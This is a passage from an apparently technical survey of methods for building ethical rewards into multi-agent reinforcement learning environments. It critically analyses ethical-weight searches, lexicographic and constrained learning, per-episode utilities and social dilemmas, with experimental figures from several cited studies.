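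The researchers expected the first result to be imperfect because the lexicographic algorithm was designed for one agent and is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium among several. Independent Q-learning generally lacks that guarantee too, so its absence may not explain why independent Q-learning did better. The comparison covers only one game and one box size, which is too little to show that merging the rewards usually reduces agents' task performance less.

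The second result is better evidence for merging, since it shows how agents behave if their owners put the task first.

### A first attempt on the full map

The original Gathering Game has a map of 16 by 32 cells. *Environment-Centered Design of Ethical Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, 2025) explains that the exact method scales so poorly that the researchers had to shrink the game to 12 cells and two agents. On the full map with five agents, the game has more than 10⁶⁴ states, so no table could hold an estimate for each one.

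Deep reinforcement learning needs no table and lets an agent act sensibly in states it has never seen. The researchers used a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Its network gives a probability for each action. Training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, but limits how far a single update can change the policy. PPO is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium.

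*An approximate process for designing ethical environments with multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Mayoral Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2024) tested this with three agents on half the map and five on the whole map. Each agent saw only a nine-by-nine area around it and needed 15 apples to survive. One of the three agents and two of the five were good gatherers. The others often failed to pick up an apple when they reached it.

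The researchers first trained the agents with an ethical weight of 10, which they assumed was more than enough, and used the result as a reference for ethical behaviour. They then trained the agents with a weight of 0 and calculated, for each agent, the weight at which its total return would be the same under both sets of policies:

w = (task return at weight 0 − task return at weight 10) ÷ (ethical return at weight 10 − ethical return at weight 0)

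In the five-agent game, this gave the highest weight for agent 5, a good gatherer:

(−125.33 + 164.65) ÷ (15.33 + 0.28) ≈ 2.5

The researchers added a small margin and retrained all the agents with a weight of 2.6. The agents' ethical returns were close to those of the reference, so the researchers stopped the search. The same process gave a weight of 2.8 for the three-agent game.

The formula resembles the exchange rate used for a single agent, but it compares two situations that differ in how every agent behaves. Whether ethical behaviour is an equilibrium depends on what one agent would gain by turning selfish while the others stayed ethical. In the stag hunt from the last section, mutual cooperation gives each hunter more than mutual defection even without an ethical reward, so the formula would never give a positive weight, yet the hunters could still learn to defect. The evidence for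 the weight of 2.6 therefore comes from the retraining rather than the formula.

The table gives each agent's task return in the five-agent game. An agent loses 1 for every step it has fewer than 15 apples, so a return near −500 means it was below 15 for almost the whole 500-step episode.

| Agent | Weight 0 | Weight 2.6 | Weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (poor gatherer) | −498.88 | −294.13 | −319.85 |
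| 2 (poor gatherer) | −499.51 | −323.51 | −335.38 |
| 3 (good gatherer) | −92.82 | −124.56 | −137.98 |
| 4 (poor gatherer) | −498.55 | −261.98 | −265.34 |
| 5 (good gatherer) | −125.33 | −138.02 | −164.65 |
| All five survive | 0% | 100% | 100% |

With the ethical reward, all the agents survived in every one of 1,000 simulations, and none took apples it didn't need.

Raising the weight from 2.6 to 10 lowered every agent's task return without making any of them more ethical. Agent 3's ethical return went from 20.93 to 20.92, and agent 5's fell from 15.95 to 15.33. In theory the best policy is the same at any weight above the threshold, so the loss must come from poorer learning. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), who present the five-agent test again in *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, explain that very large rewards can make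 a neural network's updates unstable, which is a reason to expect poorer learning at the higher weight.

The three-agent results were less clear. Both poor gatherers did worse with a weight of 10 than with 2.8, but the good gatherer did slightly better, scoring −98.18 with 10 and −100.78 with 2.8. A difference that small may be due to chance variation in training.

### The approximate embedding

In *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues replaced both steps. They no longer assumed that a weight of 10 would produce ethical behaviour, and they searched for the weight by repeated trials.

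For the reference policy, the researchers needed an algorithm that puts ethics strictly first and works with several agents. Lexicographic PPO (LPPO) already did this for one agent. It combines the objectives during training and keeps adjusting their weights, raising the ethical objective's weight when the agent starts to do worse on it and lowering that weight when the agent recovers. The researchers extended LPPO to several agents and called the result MALPPO. During training, a shared network called the critic estimates returns from every agent's observations. Each agent chooses its actions from its own observations, so the critic isn't needed after training.

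The next step is a binary search that the researchers call the Ethical Weight Finder. It works as follows.

1. Choose a range of weights whose lower end is too small and whose upper end is large enough. The researchers used 0 and 10.
2. Take the weight in the middle of the range, and train the agents on R0 + w·Re.
3. Compare their ethical returns with those of the reference policy.
4. If the returns are close enough, make this weight the new upper end. Otherwise make it the new lower end.
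5. Repeat until the range is narrow enough, here no wider than 0.2, and use the upper end.

For step 2, the researchers used MAPPO, an ordinary version of PPO for several agents that also has a shared critic. They applied the search to two settings. In one, two of the five agents were good gatherers, and in the other four were. The final ranges imply this sequence of trials:

| Trial | Two good gatherers | Four good gatherers |
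|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5: sufficient | 5: sufficient |
| 2 | 2.5: sufficient | 2.5: sufficient |
| 3 | 1.25: too small | 1.25: too small |
| 4 | 1.875: too small | 1.875: sufficient |
| 5 | 2.1875: too small | 1.5625: too small |
| 6 | 2.34375: too small | 1.71875: sufficient |

The search therefore returned a weight of 2.5 for the first setting, where two agents have to support three and each must donate much more, and about 1.72 for the second. A weight of 1.25 was bound to fail because the rewards for donating are the same as in the two-agent game, and at that weight each donation would lower the agent's total.

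A binary search is reliable only if every weight below some threshold is too small and every weight above it is sufficient. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues assume this without proof. They also trained the agents only once per weight. If the agents happened to learn badly at a sufficient weight, the search would discard that weight and every smaller one. The difference between 2.34 and 2.5 is based on one run at each, so the weights are less precise than their decimal places suggest.

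### The Nash convex hull

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues extend the convex hull to several agents by defining the Nash convex hull, the set of joint policies that are Nash equilibria for some weighting of the objectives. The Ethical Weight Finder looks for the point on this hull where the equilibria become ethical, and it computes only the few members it needs.

In the pond example with one near and one far agent, the task weight is fixed at 1. Both agents walk on if the ethical weight is below 2, and only the near agent wades in if the weight is above 2. Both joint policies are on the Nash convex hull.

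The hull is less informative than its single-agent counterpart because several Nash equilibria at the same weight can have very different returns, whereas a single agent's best policies at a given weight all have the same total return. In the stag hunt, for instance, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both on the hull at an ethical weight of 0.1. Training in the gathering game is also approximate, so the policies it produces may not be exact equilibria.

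### A test in which errors can cancel

A weight passes the test if the agents' ethical returns are close enough to those of the reference policy. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues measure this with a sum over all the agents:

|Σ (agent's ethical return − its ethical return under the reference policy)| < τ

They set the tolerance, τ, to 4. The formula adds up the differences before taking the absolute value, so one agent's extra generosity can make up for another's neglect.

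The final results from the ethical environments show how much this can hide. They come from agents that the researchers trained after the search, as described below. The table gives the difference between each agent's ethical return and its return under the reference policy.

| Agent | Two good gatherers | Four good gatherers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.81 | +0.13 |
| 2 | −0.10 | +0.13 |
| 3 | −0.92 | +0.41 |
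| 4 | −1.16 | +0.36 |
| 5 | −1.04 | −0.83 |
| Sum used by the test | −2.41 | +0.20 |
| Sum ignoring the signs | 4.03 | 1.86 |

In the first setting, the agents are well within the tolerance if the differences can cancel and just outside it if they can't. In the second, the differences sum to nearly 0 even though agent 5, the only poor gatherer, lost its whole ethical return.

The tolerance is also large compared with what the poor gatherers contribute. Agent 5's ethical return under the reference policy was only 0.83, so it could stop donating and still pass the test easily. This may be harmless here, since a poor gatherer has little to give. But a designer who wants every agent to behave ethically should check each one against a tolerance suited to what it can do.

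The test also rejects agents that are much more ethical than the reference policy. This would make sense only if the reference policy had the highest possible ethical return, and the algorithm that produces it can only approximate that. In both settings, the good gatherers did slightly better on ethics, on average, than they did under the reference policy. A designer could fix this by rejecting a weight only when an agent falls short of the reference.

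### The five-agent results

In these tests an agent needed 40 apples to survive, the box held 15, and an episode lasted 500 steps. A good gatherer had an 85 per cent chance of picking up an apple from the ground, and a poor one 15 per cent.

After choosing the weights, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues trained new agents in the two ethical environments. They used independent PPO, in which each agent has its own networks and no shared critic, to check that the agents would learn ethical behaviour without help coordinating. The table gives the share of episodes in which all five agents survived.

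| Policies | Two good gatherers | Four good gatherers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with an ethical weight of 0 | 10% | 66% |
| Reference policy | 100% | 99% |
| Trained in the ethical environment | 100% | 98% |

The good gatherers learned to put their surplus in the box, and agents took from it only when they had too few apples to survive. Behaviour and survival both matched the results on the small grid.

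The returns of individual agents, averaged over 2,000 episodes in the next table, are less reassuring. Rewards later in an episode count for less, so these returns are not on the same scale as those in the 2024 tests.

| Setting and agent | Ethical return, reference | Ethical return, learned | Task return, reference | Task return, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two good gatherers: 1 (good) | 17.54 | 18.35 | 26.15 | 27.18 |
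| 2 (good) | 17.61 | 17.51 | 26.40 | 26.17 |
| 3 (poor) | 1.69 | 0.77 | −8.01 | −8.85 |
| 4 (poor) | 1.70 | 0.54 | −7.83 | −10.16 |
| 5 (poor) | 1.64 | 0.60 | −7.63 | −10.36 |
| Four good gatherers: 1 (good) | 7.13 | 7.26 | 19.11 | 19.70 |
| 2 (good) | 6.96 | 7.09 | 18.59 | 18.10 |
| 3 (good) | 7.08 | 7.49 | 18.75 | 20.30 |
| 4 (good) | 7.05 | 7.41 | 18.65 | 20.40 |
| 5 (poor) | 0.83 | 0.00 | −7.93 | −18.10 |

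The good gatherers had better task returns on average under the learned policies than under the reference policy, but every poor gatherer did worse. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues' statement that the learned policies achieve better task returns therefore holds only for the good gatherers. The largest loss was in the second setting, where the only poor gatherer had a task return of −18.10, compared with −7.93 under the reference policy. The researchers found that the good gatherers had learned to collect apples faster, which left fewer for the others.

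That agent still nearly always survived, but it probably reached 40 apples later than it would have under the reference policy. The survival rate measures only whether everybody reaches 40, while the task return also falls by 1 for every step an agent spends below it. A designer who looked only at survival would see a change of one percentage point and miss the delay.

The test for a sufficient weight would not detect it either, because it compares only ethical returns, not task performance. As on the small grid, agents get no ethical reward for leaving apples on the ground for a poor gatherer.

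An earlier workshop paper on the same experiment, *Designing ethical environments using multi-agent reinforcement learning* by Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, makes the good gatherers' improvement look much larger than it was. It lists their average task return under the reference policy in the first setting as 18.38, but the two agents' individual returns average about 26.3, the figure the later paper uses. Under the learned policies, their return averaged about 26.7.

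The researchers also tested a weight of 5, which was larger than necessary. The agents' task returns were noticeably lower and their ethical returns only marginally higher. Together with the 2024 results, this supports the advice to look for a small weight, although any weight in the right region seems to work.

These experiments show that agents can learn to share in a large game that they see only in part. They are weaker evidence that any agent would learn to share, which is what the method is meant to achieve. All the agents in the five-agent tests used some version of PPO, and the researchers did not check whether the learned policies were equilibria. One way to check is to fix four agents' policies and train the fifth to maximise its total reward. If it found a selfish policy with a higher total reward than sharing, the weight would be too small for an environment open to other people's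 agents.

Mayoral-Macau's doctoral summary mentions experiments in which the approximate method achieved the same result as the exact one on the small grid, where both can run, but it gives no figures to show how close the two were.

### The cost of finding the weight

On the small grid, calculating the weight took about an hour and training the agents took a day. In the five-agent game, searching for the weight takes more computation than the final training, because each weight tried requires a full training run. For each setting, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues ran MALPPO once and MAPPO six times.

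The reported total is 420 million training steps per setting. The MAPPO runs averaged 70 million steps, so six of them account for all 420 million. The reference policy took another 80 million, which suggests a true total of about 500 million.

Halving the final range would require only one more run, but repeating each trial several times to guard against unlucky training would multiply the number of runs. Mayoral-Macau plans to speed up the search with Optimistic Linear Support, the algorithm that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used to calculate the weights on the small grid. It uses the returns of the policies found so far to choose the next weight to try, instead of always taking the middle of the range.

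*Safety embedding* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) goes further and suggests dropping the search, which took six of the seven training runs in the design process (85.71 per cent). LPPO already adjusts a weight as it learns, so the paper suggests using that weight's final value in the merged reward.

The researchers tested this with a single simulated car that had to reach the end of a road safely. In all three training runs, the weight on safety settled at about 5.7. The car trained by LPPO reached its destination in 98.7 per cent of test episodes. A new car trained on the merged reward with this weight never crashed, but it drove at about 7.5 kilometres an hour and never reached its destination within the time limit.

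The researchers blame the safety reward, which penalised slow driving too little. At 10 kilometres an hour, a car lost 0.35 per step for its speed but could gain up to 0.625 for staying in the middle of the right-hand lane. On a more complicated road, a car trained with the same weight reached its destination in 98 per cent of episodes, though it didn't keep right as instructed. The final LPPO weight may not be close to the smallest weight that would suffice. The researchers suggest using it as the upper limit for a binary search, which would shorten the search but not eliminate it.

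## Strict priorities and limits in place of weights

Every method in the earlier sections produces a single ethical weight. When states and actions are finite, a large enough weight gives ethics total priority over the task. A designer may instead want a rule that no weight can express, such as "at most one violation in any episode".

Suppose a rule allows at most one norm violation per episode. One agent breaks the norm once in every episode, while another breaks it twice in half its episodes and never in the rest. Both earn the same on the task. Only the first agent obeys the rule, but both average one violation per episode. A weighted sum of expected returns depends only on averages, so it scores the two agents equally whatever the weight.

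A limit of zero doesn't have this problem, because an agent can't commit fewer than zero violations. If the average is zero, no episode contains a violation, so a weight large enough to bring the average down to zero enforces the rule in every episode.

Part of the difficulty is that the state does not record the number of violations so far. If it did, the designer could write an ethical reward that penalises only the second violation and any after it. "At most one violation" would then become "no penalised violations", which is another limit of zero, and a large enough weight would enforce it, provided some policy could comply. Some of the methods below extend the state in this way.

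### The case against linear rewards

Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) started this line of criticism in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*. They observed that ethical, legal and safety frameworks for AI all have to include several factors that may conflict. These frameworks can be written as utility functions, but the researchers argued that maximising the expected value of a single number suits them poorly. They proposed keeping the objectives separate and choosing actions by a non-linear rule. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) made the same argument in response to David Silver and others, who had claimed that maximising reward is enough to produce all intelligence.

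*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows how this can be consistent with the proof that a weight can give ethics strict priority. A single reward can make any policy come out best, as long as the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. If the reward must also rank all the other policies correctly, it can reproduce only rankings that come from a weighted sum, which excludes lexicographic orderings except in degenerate cases.

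The ranking of the other policies matters because training often misses the best one. In the first section's example of a strong gatherer, a weight of 1 correctly ranks outcome 4 first, with a task return of 4 and an ethical return of 10. If the agent misses it, strict priority would rank outcome 5 next, which is just as ethical but wastes time. But the weighted sum ranks outcome 2 next, which has half the ethical return.

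A weight of 10 ranks all five outcomes correctly but still misranks some mixtures. An agent that follows outcome 4 in 99 per cent of episodes and keeps every apple in the rest averages 4.06 on the task and 9.9 on ethics. Its total of 103.06 beats outcome 5's 102, although strict priority ranks it lower. Raising the weight makes such errors smaller but does not remove them. Weights can therefore approximate strict priority, so the objection to them is much stronger for limits such as "at most one violation", which no weight comes close to reproducing.

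### Learning with a strict priority

An agent can also learn to follow a lexicographic ordering directly. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a version of Q-learning that keeps a separate table of estimates for each objective. With an ethical table Qe and a task table Q0, the agent chooses an action in state s in two steps:

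1. Keep every action a for which Qe(s, a) ≥ (highest Qe in s) − τ.
2. Among those, take the action with the highest Q0(s, a).

The same filter applies during learning. When the agent updates a task estimate, it considers only actions in the next state that pass the ethical test. Otherwise it would overrate moves that improve task performance only if it later acts unethically.

The tolerance τ is necessary because estimates from noisy experience are almost never exactly equal, so without it the task would rarely affect which action the agent chooses. To guarantee the lexicographic optimum, τ must be smaller than the gap between any two actions whose true values differ, and a designer usually can't know that gap in advance. With a larger tolerance, the agent can lose up to τ/(1 − γ) of ethical return, because small losses add up over many steps. If τ is 0.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.8,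 the loss can reach 0.5.

For neural networks, the researchers turn the priority into a constraint. The agent maximises its task performance, K0, as long as its ethical performance, Ke, stays within τ of the best level it has reached, ke. A multiplier λ enforces this:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(ke − τ − Ke))

Each update adjusts the policy to improve K0 + λKe, and η sets how fast λ changes. Lexicographic PPO works this way, and the researchers discussed in the last section extended it to several agents.

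Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithms with three constrained-learning methods in three safety tests, with ten runs each. When the agent had to balance a pole on a cart without leaving a safe region, the deep version of lexicographic Q-learning earned the most reward of the safer algorithms. In a grid with dangerous squares, the same algorithm was the safest of all but never earned any reward, much like the car in the earlier example that avoids every risk by staying parked.

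In the third test, a car had to cross a busy junction. Every algorithm learned to earn more reward but still crashed about as often as an agent that acted at random. The researchers call this failing gracefully. It would be a poor outcome for an ethical objective, because an agent that can't learn to avoid harm keeps pursuing its task, when a designer would probably prefer it to stop.

Later methods change how the agent combines the objectives during training. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimates which policy change would improve each objective, then looks for a single change that respects the objectives' order of priority. It warns that noise in the estimates may mislead the algorithm. *LPPG-RL* (2025) uses projections to find policy changes that suit the higher-priority objectives.

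Strict priority can require large task losses for tiny ethical gains. A thresholded lexicographic ordering avoids this by treating all ethical returns at or above a threshold c as equally good. It ranks policies by the smaller of their ethical return and c, and breaks ties by task return. With c = 6, the strong gatherer's best deterministic policy is outcome 3, which no weight could select.

If the agent may mix policies, it can do better still. If it follows the policy for outcome 2 in 80 per cent of episodes and the policy for outcome 4 in the rest, it averages 7.2 on the task and exactly 6 on ethics, which meets the threshold. But its ethical return is only 5 whenever it follows the policy for outcome 2, so it falls below the threshold in most episodes.

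### A limit that sets its own weight

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit, d, on the average number of violations per episode, and the agent maximises its reward within that limit. Vishwanath and colleagues found only three machine-ethics papers that used constrained or safe reinforcement learning, compared with 13 that used multi-objective methods.

The usual algorithm subtracts λ from the reward for each violation and adjusts λ as training goes on:

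λ ← λ + η × (average violations in recent episodes − d)

It also keeps λ between zero and some maximum. Suppose the limit is one violation per episode, λ is 2 and η is 0.1. If the agent averages three violations per episode, λ rises to 2.2. If the average then drops to 0.5, λ falls to 2.15. If the agent stays below the limit even without a penalty, λ eventually falls to zero.

This Lagrange multiplier sets the trade-off between task and ethics, as the ethical weight does, but it is learned during training, without a model of the environment or a separate search. The designer chooses a limit in units that people understand, but needs some idea of what is achievable. Skalse and colleagues consider it an advantage of lexicographic learning that it makes an agent as safe as it can be without anyone having to specify how safe that is.

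The final value of λ can't always serve as the weight in an environment for other people's agents. In the gatherer example, meeting a limit of at least 6 on the average ethical return requires the mixture described above. The matching λ is 0.8, the weight at which outcomes 2 and 4 tie, so a new agent trained with that weight could settle on outcome 2 and miss the limit.

The constraint also applies only to averages. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2023) study budgets that an agent must not exceed at any moment, such as a car's fuel supply. They prove that policies that satisfy a limit on average can exceed such a budget by an arbitrarily large amount. Setting a stricter average limit to compensate can lose an arbitrarily large amount of reward.

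Their solution is to include the cost so far in the state and forbid any action that might push the total over the budget. Because the agent can see how much of the budget is left, it doesn't have to choose between being too cautious and risking exceeding the budget. This leaves an ordinary problem with one reward, which any standard algorithm can solve.

This is computationally hard (NP-hard) in general, because it includes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. The difficulty comes from costs that take many different values. Counting whole violations is much easier, since a budget of one has only two safe counts, zero and one. But no policy can comply if chance can force a violation on an agent that has used up its budget.

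### Averaging before or after judging

A third approach replaces the weighted sum with a non-linear utility function. For example, an episode might be worth its task return if it contains at most one violation, and nothing otherwise. The designer must then decide whether to apply this function to the agent's average results or to each episode.

| | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Average | Utility of the average | Average of the utilities |
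|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven agent | 40 points, 2 violations | 30 points, 0 violations | 35 points, 1 violation | 35 | (0 + 30)/2 = 15 |
| Steady agent | 34 points, 1 violation | 34 points, 1 violation | 34 points, 1 violation | 34 | 34 |

The uneven agent is better when judged on its average returns, because its clean episode makes up for the bad one. This criterion is called scalarised expected returns (SER). The steady agent is far better under expected scalarised returns (ESR), which judges each episode separately. A weighted sum gives the same ranking under both criteria, and here it ranks the uneven agent higher at any weight because the two agents' averages differ only in task return.

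Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020), in *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games*, recommend SER when users care about the average over many rounds and ESR when each round matters on its own. SER suits a limit on a factory's yearly emissions, but ESR is the better fit for injuries, because a safe day doesn't undo an injury from the day before.

Judging each episode separately, as ESR does, can lower the average returns. Lin and colleagues give an example with three actions that yield (0.4, 0.4), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and a utility equal to the sum of the two square roots. ESR selects the first action because its utility is about 1.26, while each of the others has a utility of 1. But tossing a coin between the other two would average (0.5, 0.5), which is better on both objectives. Lin and colleagues count this against ESR, although it is the intended effect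 for a designer who wants every episode to be acceptable.

### The Craftax experiment

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, compared these approaches in Craftax, a survival game in which a single agent gathers resources, makes tools and explores randomly generated levels. They set it three dilemmas:

- In No Killing, harmless creatures such as cows are easy food, and each one the agent kills is a violation. It can grow plants instead.
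- In Sustainability, wood is valuable, and each unit after the eighth in an episode is a violation.
- In Proportional Force, killing a hostile creature from more than five tiles away is a violation.

The researchers trained each version of the agent three times from different random starting points (seeds), for a total of 183 runs of a billion steps each.

| Training method | What varied | Runs |
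|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty of 10 per violation | Episode ends at the first violation, the fourth or neither; also agents with no penalty | 30 |
| Weighted sum | Five weights from 0.1 to 10 | 45 |
| Lagrange multiplier | Average limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 violations | 36 |
| Per-episode utility | Zero tolerance, written by hand or learned from examples; limits of 1, 2 and 4 | 36 |
| Checks on the per-episode method | Extra observations with a weighted sum; no discounting | 36 |

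With R0 as the episode's task return, v as the number of violations and k as the limit, the per-episode utility was

u = σ(12(k + 0.5 − v)) × R0 − ρv, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ is a gate that is close to 1 when the agent is within the limit and close to 0 when it isn't. The parameter ρ is a small penalty for each violation, equal to 1 in the versions with limits of 1, 2 and 4. For an episode with a task return of 34 and a limit of 1, the utility is 34 with no violations, 32.9 with one and −1.9 with two.

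To train the agent on u, the researchers rewarded it at each step with the change in u since the previous step. Without discounting, these changes add up exactly to the utility of the whole episode, but the main runs used a discount factor of 0.99. An agent with 20 points and one violation would lose about 21 by committing a second. The agent also saw its running totals, because the right action depends on how close it is to the limit.

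After training, the researchers tested all the agents in the same way, counting every violation and never ending an episode as a punishment. With no ethical penalty, the agent scored about 37 points and killed a harmless creature in 95 per cent of No Killing episodes. Bringing violations close to zero lowered the agent's return by between 5.2 and 6.2 points, or about 16 per cent, with little difference between methods. The Lagrange multiplier was not really tested near zero violations in No Killing, because its tightest limit still allowed an average of half a kill per episode.

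Theory predicts this similarity. Return and violations are both averaged over episodes, so some weighted sum can reach any point on the best trade-off between them. A method that evaluates each episode separately can differ from a weighted sum only in how it spreads violations across episodes. The researchers therefore compared agents with similar returns in No Killing, using about 2,400 episodes per agent.

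| Training | Average return | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode utility, limit of 1 | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrange multiplier, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum, weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The per-episode method did best, but only slightly better than the Lagrange multiplier. The weighted-sum agent it was compared with killed nearly twice as often per step, so that agent's bad episodes partly reflect its higher average kill rate. Singh and colleagues say the comparison favours the weighted sum, which had a slightly higher return, but agents in this game earn more by killing more. A better comparison is with a weighted-sum agent that scored 32.9 points, less than the per-episode agent. That weighted-sum agent's worst tenth of episodes still averaged 1.18 kills.

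To check whether the per-episode agent did better only because it could see its running totals, the researchers gave the same information to agents trained on a weighted sum. One of these scored 32.5 points, and its worst tenth averaged 1.12 kills, close to the ordinary weighted-sum agent that scored 32.9 points. The extra information therefore explains little of the difference, although the returns in this check did not closely match the per-episode agent's 34.2.

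The gap was wider in Sustainability. At about 34.5 points, the worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.14 violations under the per-episode utility and 3.73 under the Lagrange multiplier. The per-episode agents still exceeded their limit in 10 per cent of episodes. If those breaches had been spread evenly over the three training runs, the worst tenth would have averaged at least 2 violations, so most of the breaches probably came from one run.

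The researchers conclude that the per-episode limit reduces return no more than the Lagrangian method does. With a limit of one, the agent scored 2.9 points less than the unpenalised agent, and the Lagrangian agent scored 2.7 points less. Both figures are uncertain by more than a point either way, so the comparison could have missed a modest extra loss.

The results under looser limits give reason to suspect that the per-episode agent missed better policies. Raising the limit from one kill to two to four should let it earn at least as much, but its return fell from 34.2 to 34.0 to 33.2. Singh and colleagues say the return didn't improve because most of the temptation lies in the first kill. Yet the weighted-sum agent in the table, which was also penalised 1 point per kill, almost always stayed within a limit of four and earned 35.3. The per-episode agent could have adopted the same policy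 but didn't find it. Discounting may be partly to blame, since the researchers estimate that it lowered the method's return by about 3 points in No Killing.

Proportional Force posed no dilemma, because even the unpenalised agent almost never struck from a distance. But it revealed a danger in learning the utility function from examples. None of the example episodes contained more than one violation, and the learned function rated high-scoring episodes with three violations above those with one. Agents trained with this function lost about 1.5 points and were no safer.

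The study used only three seeds per version and two working dilemmas in one game, so it is stronger evidence that averages can hide bad episodes than that one training method is superior. The per-episode utility discourages breaches but does not prevent them. The researchers have not yet compared it with a hard budget of the kind McMahan and Zhu describe.

### What changes with several agents

With strict priorities, there may be no stable joint policy. Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut, which earns it 1, or go the long way, which earns 0. Another agent can wait in the shortcut to cause a collision and claim compensation. Waiting earns that agent 1 if the robot comes and loses it 1 otherwise, while staying away earns it 0. A collision gives the robot an ethical return of −1.

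A robot that puts ethics first must go the long way if there is any chance that the other agent is waiting at the shortcut. The other agent is then better off staying away, which makes the shortcut safe, so the robot takes it and the other agent returns. No pair of strategies is therefore stable, even if the agents may randomise.

Using a weight w instead of a strict priority restores an equilibrium but does not preserve the priority. In that equilibrium, for any w above 1, the robot takes the shortcut half the time and the other agent waits there with probability 1/w. They collide in 5 per cent of episodes at w = 10, and no finite weight eliminates collisions. The theorems for several agents avoid such cases by assuming that each agent has a policy that is best-ethical whatever the others do.

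*Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference* (2025) studies agents that each rank their objectives. At each level of priority, an agent chooses only among plans that preserve what it achieved on more important objectives, and the method looks for an approximate equilibrium. The agents plan trajectories using known dynamics, so the method doesn't replace trial-and-error learning. Strict priorities also require the designer to control every agent's algorithm, which environment design was meant to avoid.

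A designer who uses limits must first decide whose violations count. If each agent has its own limit, the natural goal is a constrained Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better without breaking its limit. *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* (2023) assumes that each agent can meet its limit whatever the others do. In the apple grid, a limit on greed satisfies this assumption because an agent can always avoid taking apples it doesn't need. A limit on the time an agent spends short of food doesn't, because the other agent may get to the apples first.

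Agents with separate tasks can compete over a shared limit. If two agents may commit one violation between them, each has a reason to commit it first. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) divides a shared budget among agents, but they don't compete over it because they all receive the same task reward. *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025) gives cooperating agents individual constraints. It identifies the exponential growth of joint states and actions as a central difficulty, and criticises earlier methods for assuming that every agent can see the whole state.

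A shield, which is a filter on actions, is another way to enforce a rule about single episodes. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states a safety rule for the whole group in formal logic, then splits it into contracts that specify what each agent must do. The rule applies to every run rather than to the average, but someone must be able to impose the shields on all the agents.

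Per-episode utilities have a theoretical advantage. Rădulescu and colleagues prove that one-shot games always have a Nash equilibrium under ESR, because applying each agent's utility to every outcome produces an ordinary game. Under SER, which applies the utility to average returns, an equilibrium may not exist. In their example, both agents receive the same pair of returns, but one wants the two averages to be as unequal as possible and the other wants them balanced, so one of them can always gain by changing its policy. The argument for ESR also works for episodes of limited length if the state includes every agent's running totals.

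The step-by-step reward from the Craftax study would also suit environment design, because the environment could calculate it and give it to other people's agents. Those agents would need to see the running totals, and their owners would have to use little or no discounting. Enforcing a limit of one violation would also mean recording in the state whether each agent has committed none, one or more than one, which multiplies the number of states by 243 with five agents.

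The utility function would have to change for the gathering game, where poor gatherers have negative task returns. An agent with a return of −18 and no violations has a utility of −18. If it exceeded a limit of one violation, the task term would shrink almost to zero and its utility would rise to about −2, so it would gain by breaking the rule. Adding a constant large enough to keep every task return positive would prevent this.

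## Building concern for others into the agents' own rewards

The ethical rewards in the earlier sections depend on an agent's own acts, whether or not anybody benefits. Other researchers make an agent's reward depend on how well the other agents do. This work grew out of the study of social dilemmas, in which each agent does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

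In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma, two agents each decide whether to cooperate or defect. The table lists the row agent's reward first.

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is dominant, because it earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two selfish learners therefore end up with 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

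### Whose return counts

Suppose both agents defect and one of them starts to cooperate. Its own reward falls from 1 to 0, but the other agent's rises from 1 to 5, so the total rises from 2 to 5. If the other agent then cooperates too, its reward falls from 5 to 3 and the total rises to 6. Each agent lowers its own reward by switching, but both end up with 3 instead of 1. Whether ethical behaviour reduces the return here depends on whether we measure the return of the agent that switches or of the whole group.

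In *Embedded Safety-Aligned Intelligence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Rathva and Mishra (2026) trained agents that could earn 5 by stealing or 1 by helping their neighbours, and that lost reward for predicted harm. When the weight on this penalty rose from 0.078 to 0.085, the share of helpful choices jumped from 5 to 100 per cent. Across all the weights tested, the final reward fell from 480 to 96. That is exactly the five-to-one ratio between the rewards for stealing and helping, so the total apparently counts only the agents' own rewards, not what their neighbours gained. The test used one simple environment and only one or two training runs per setting.

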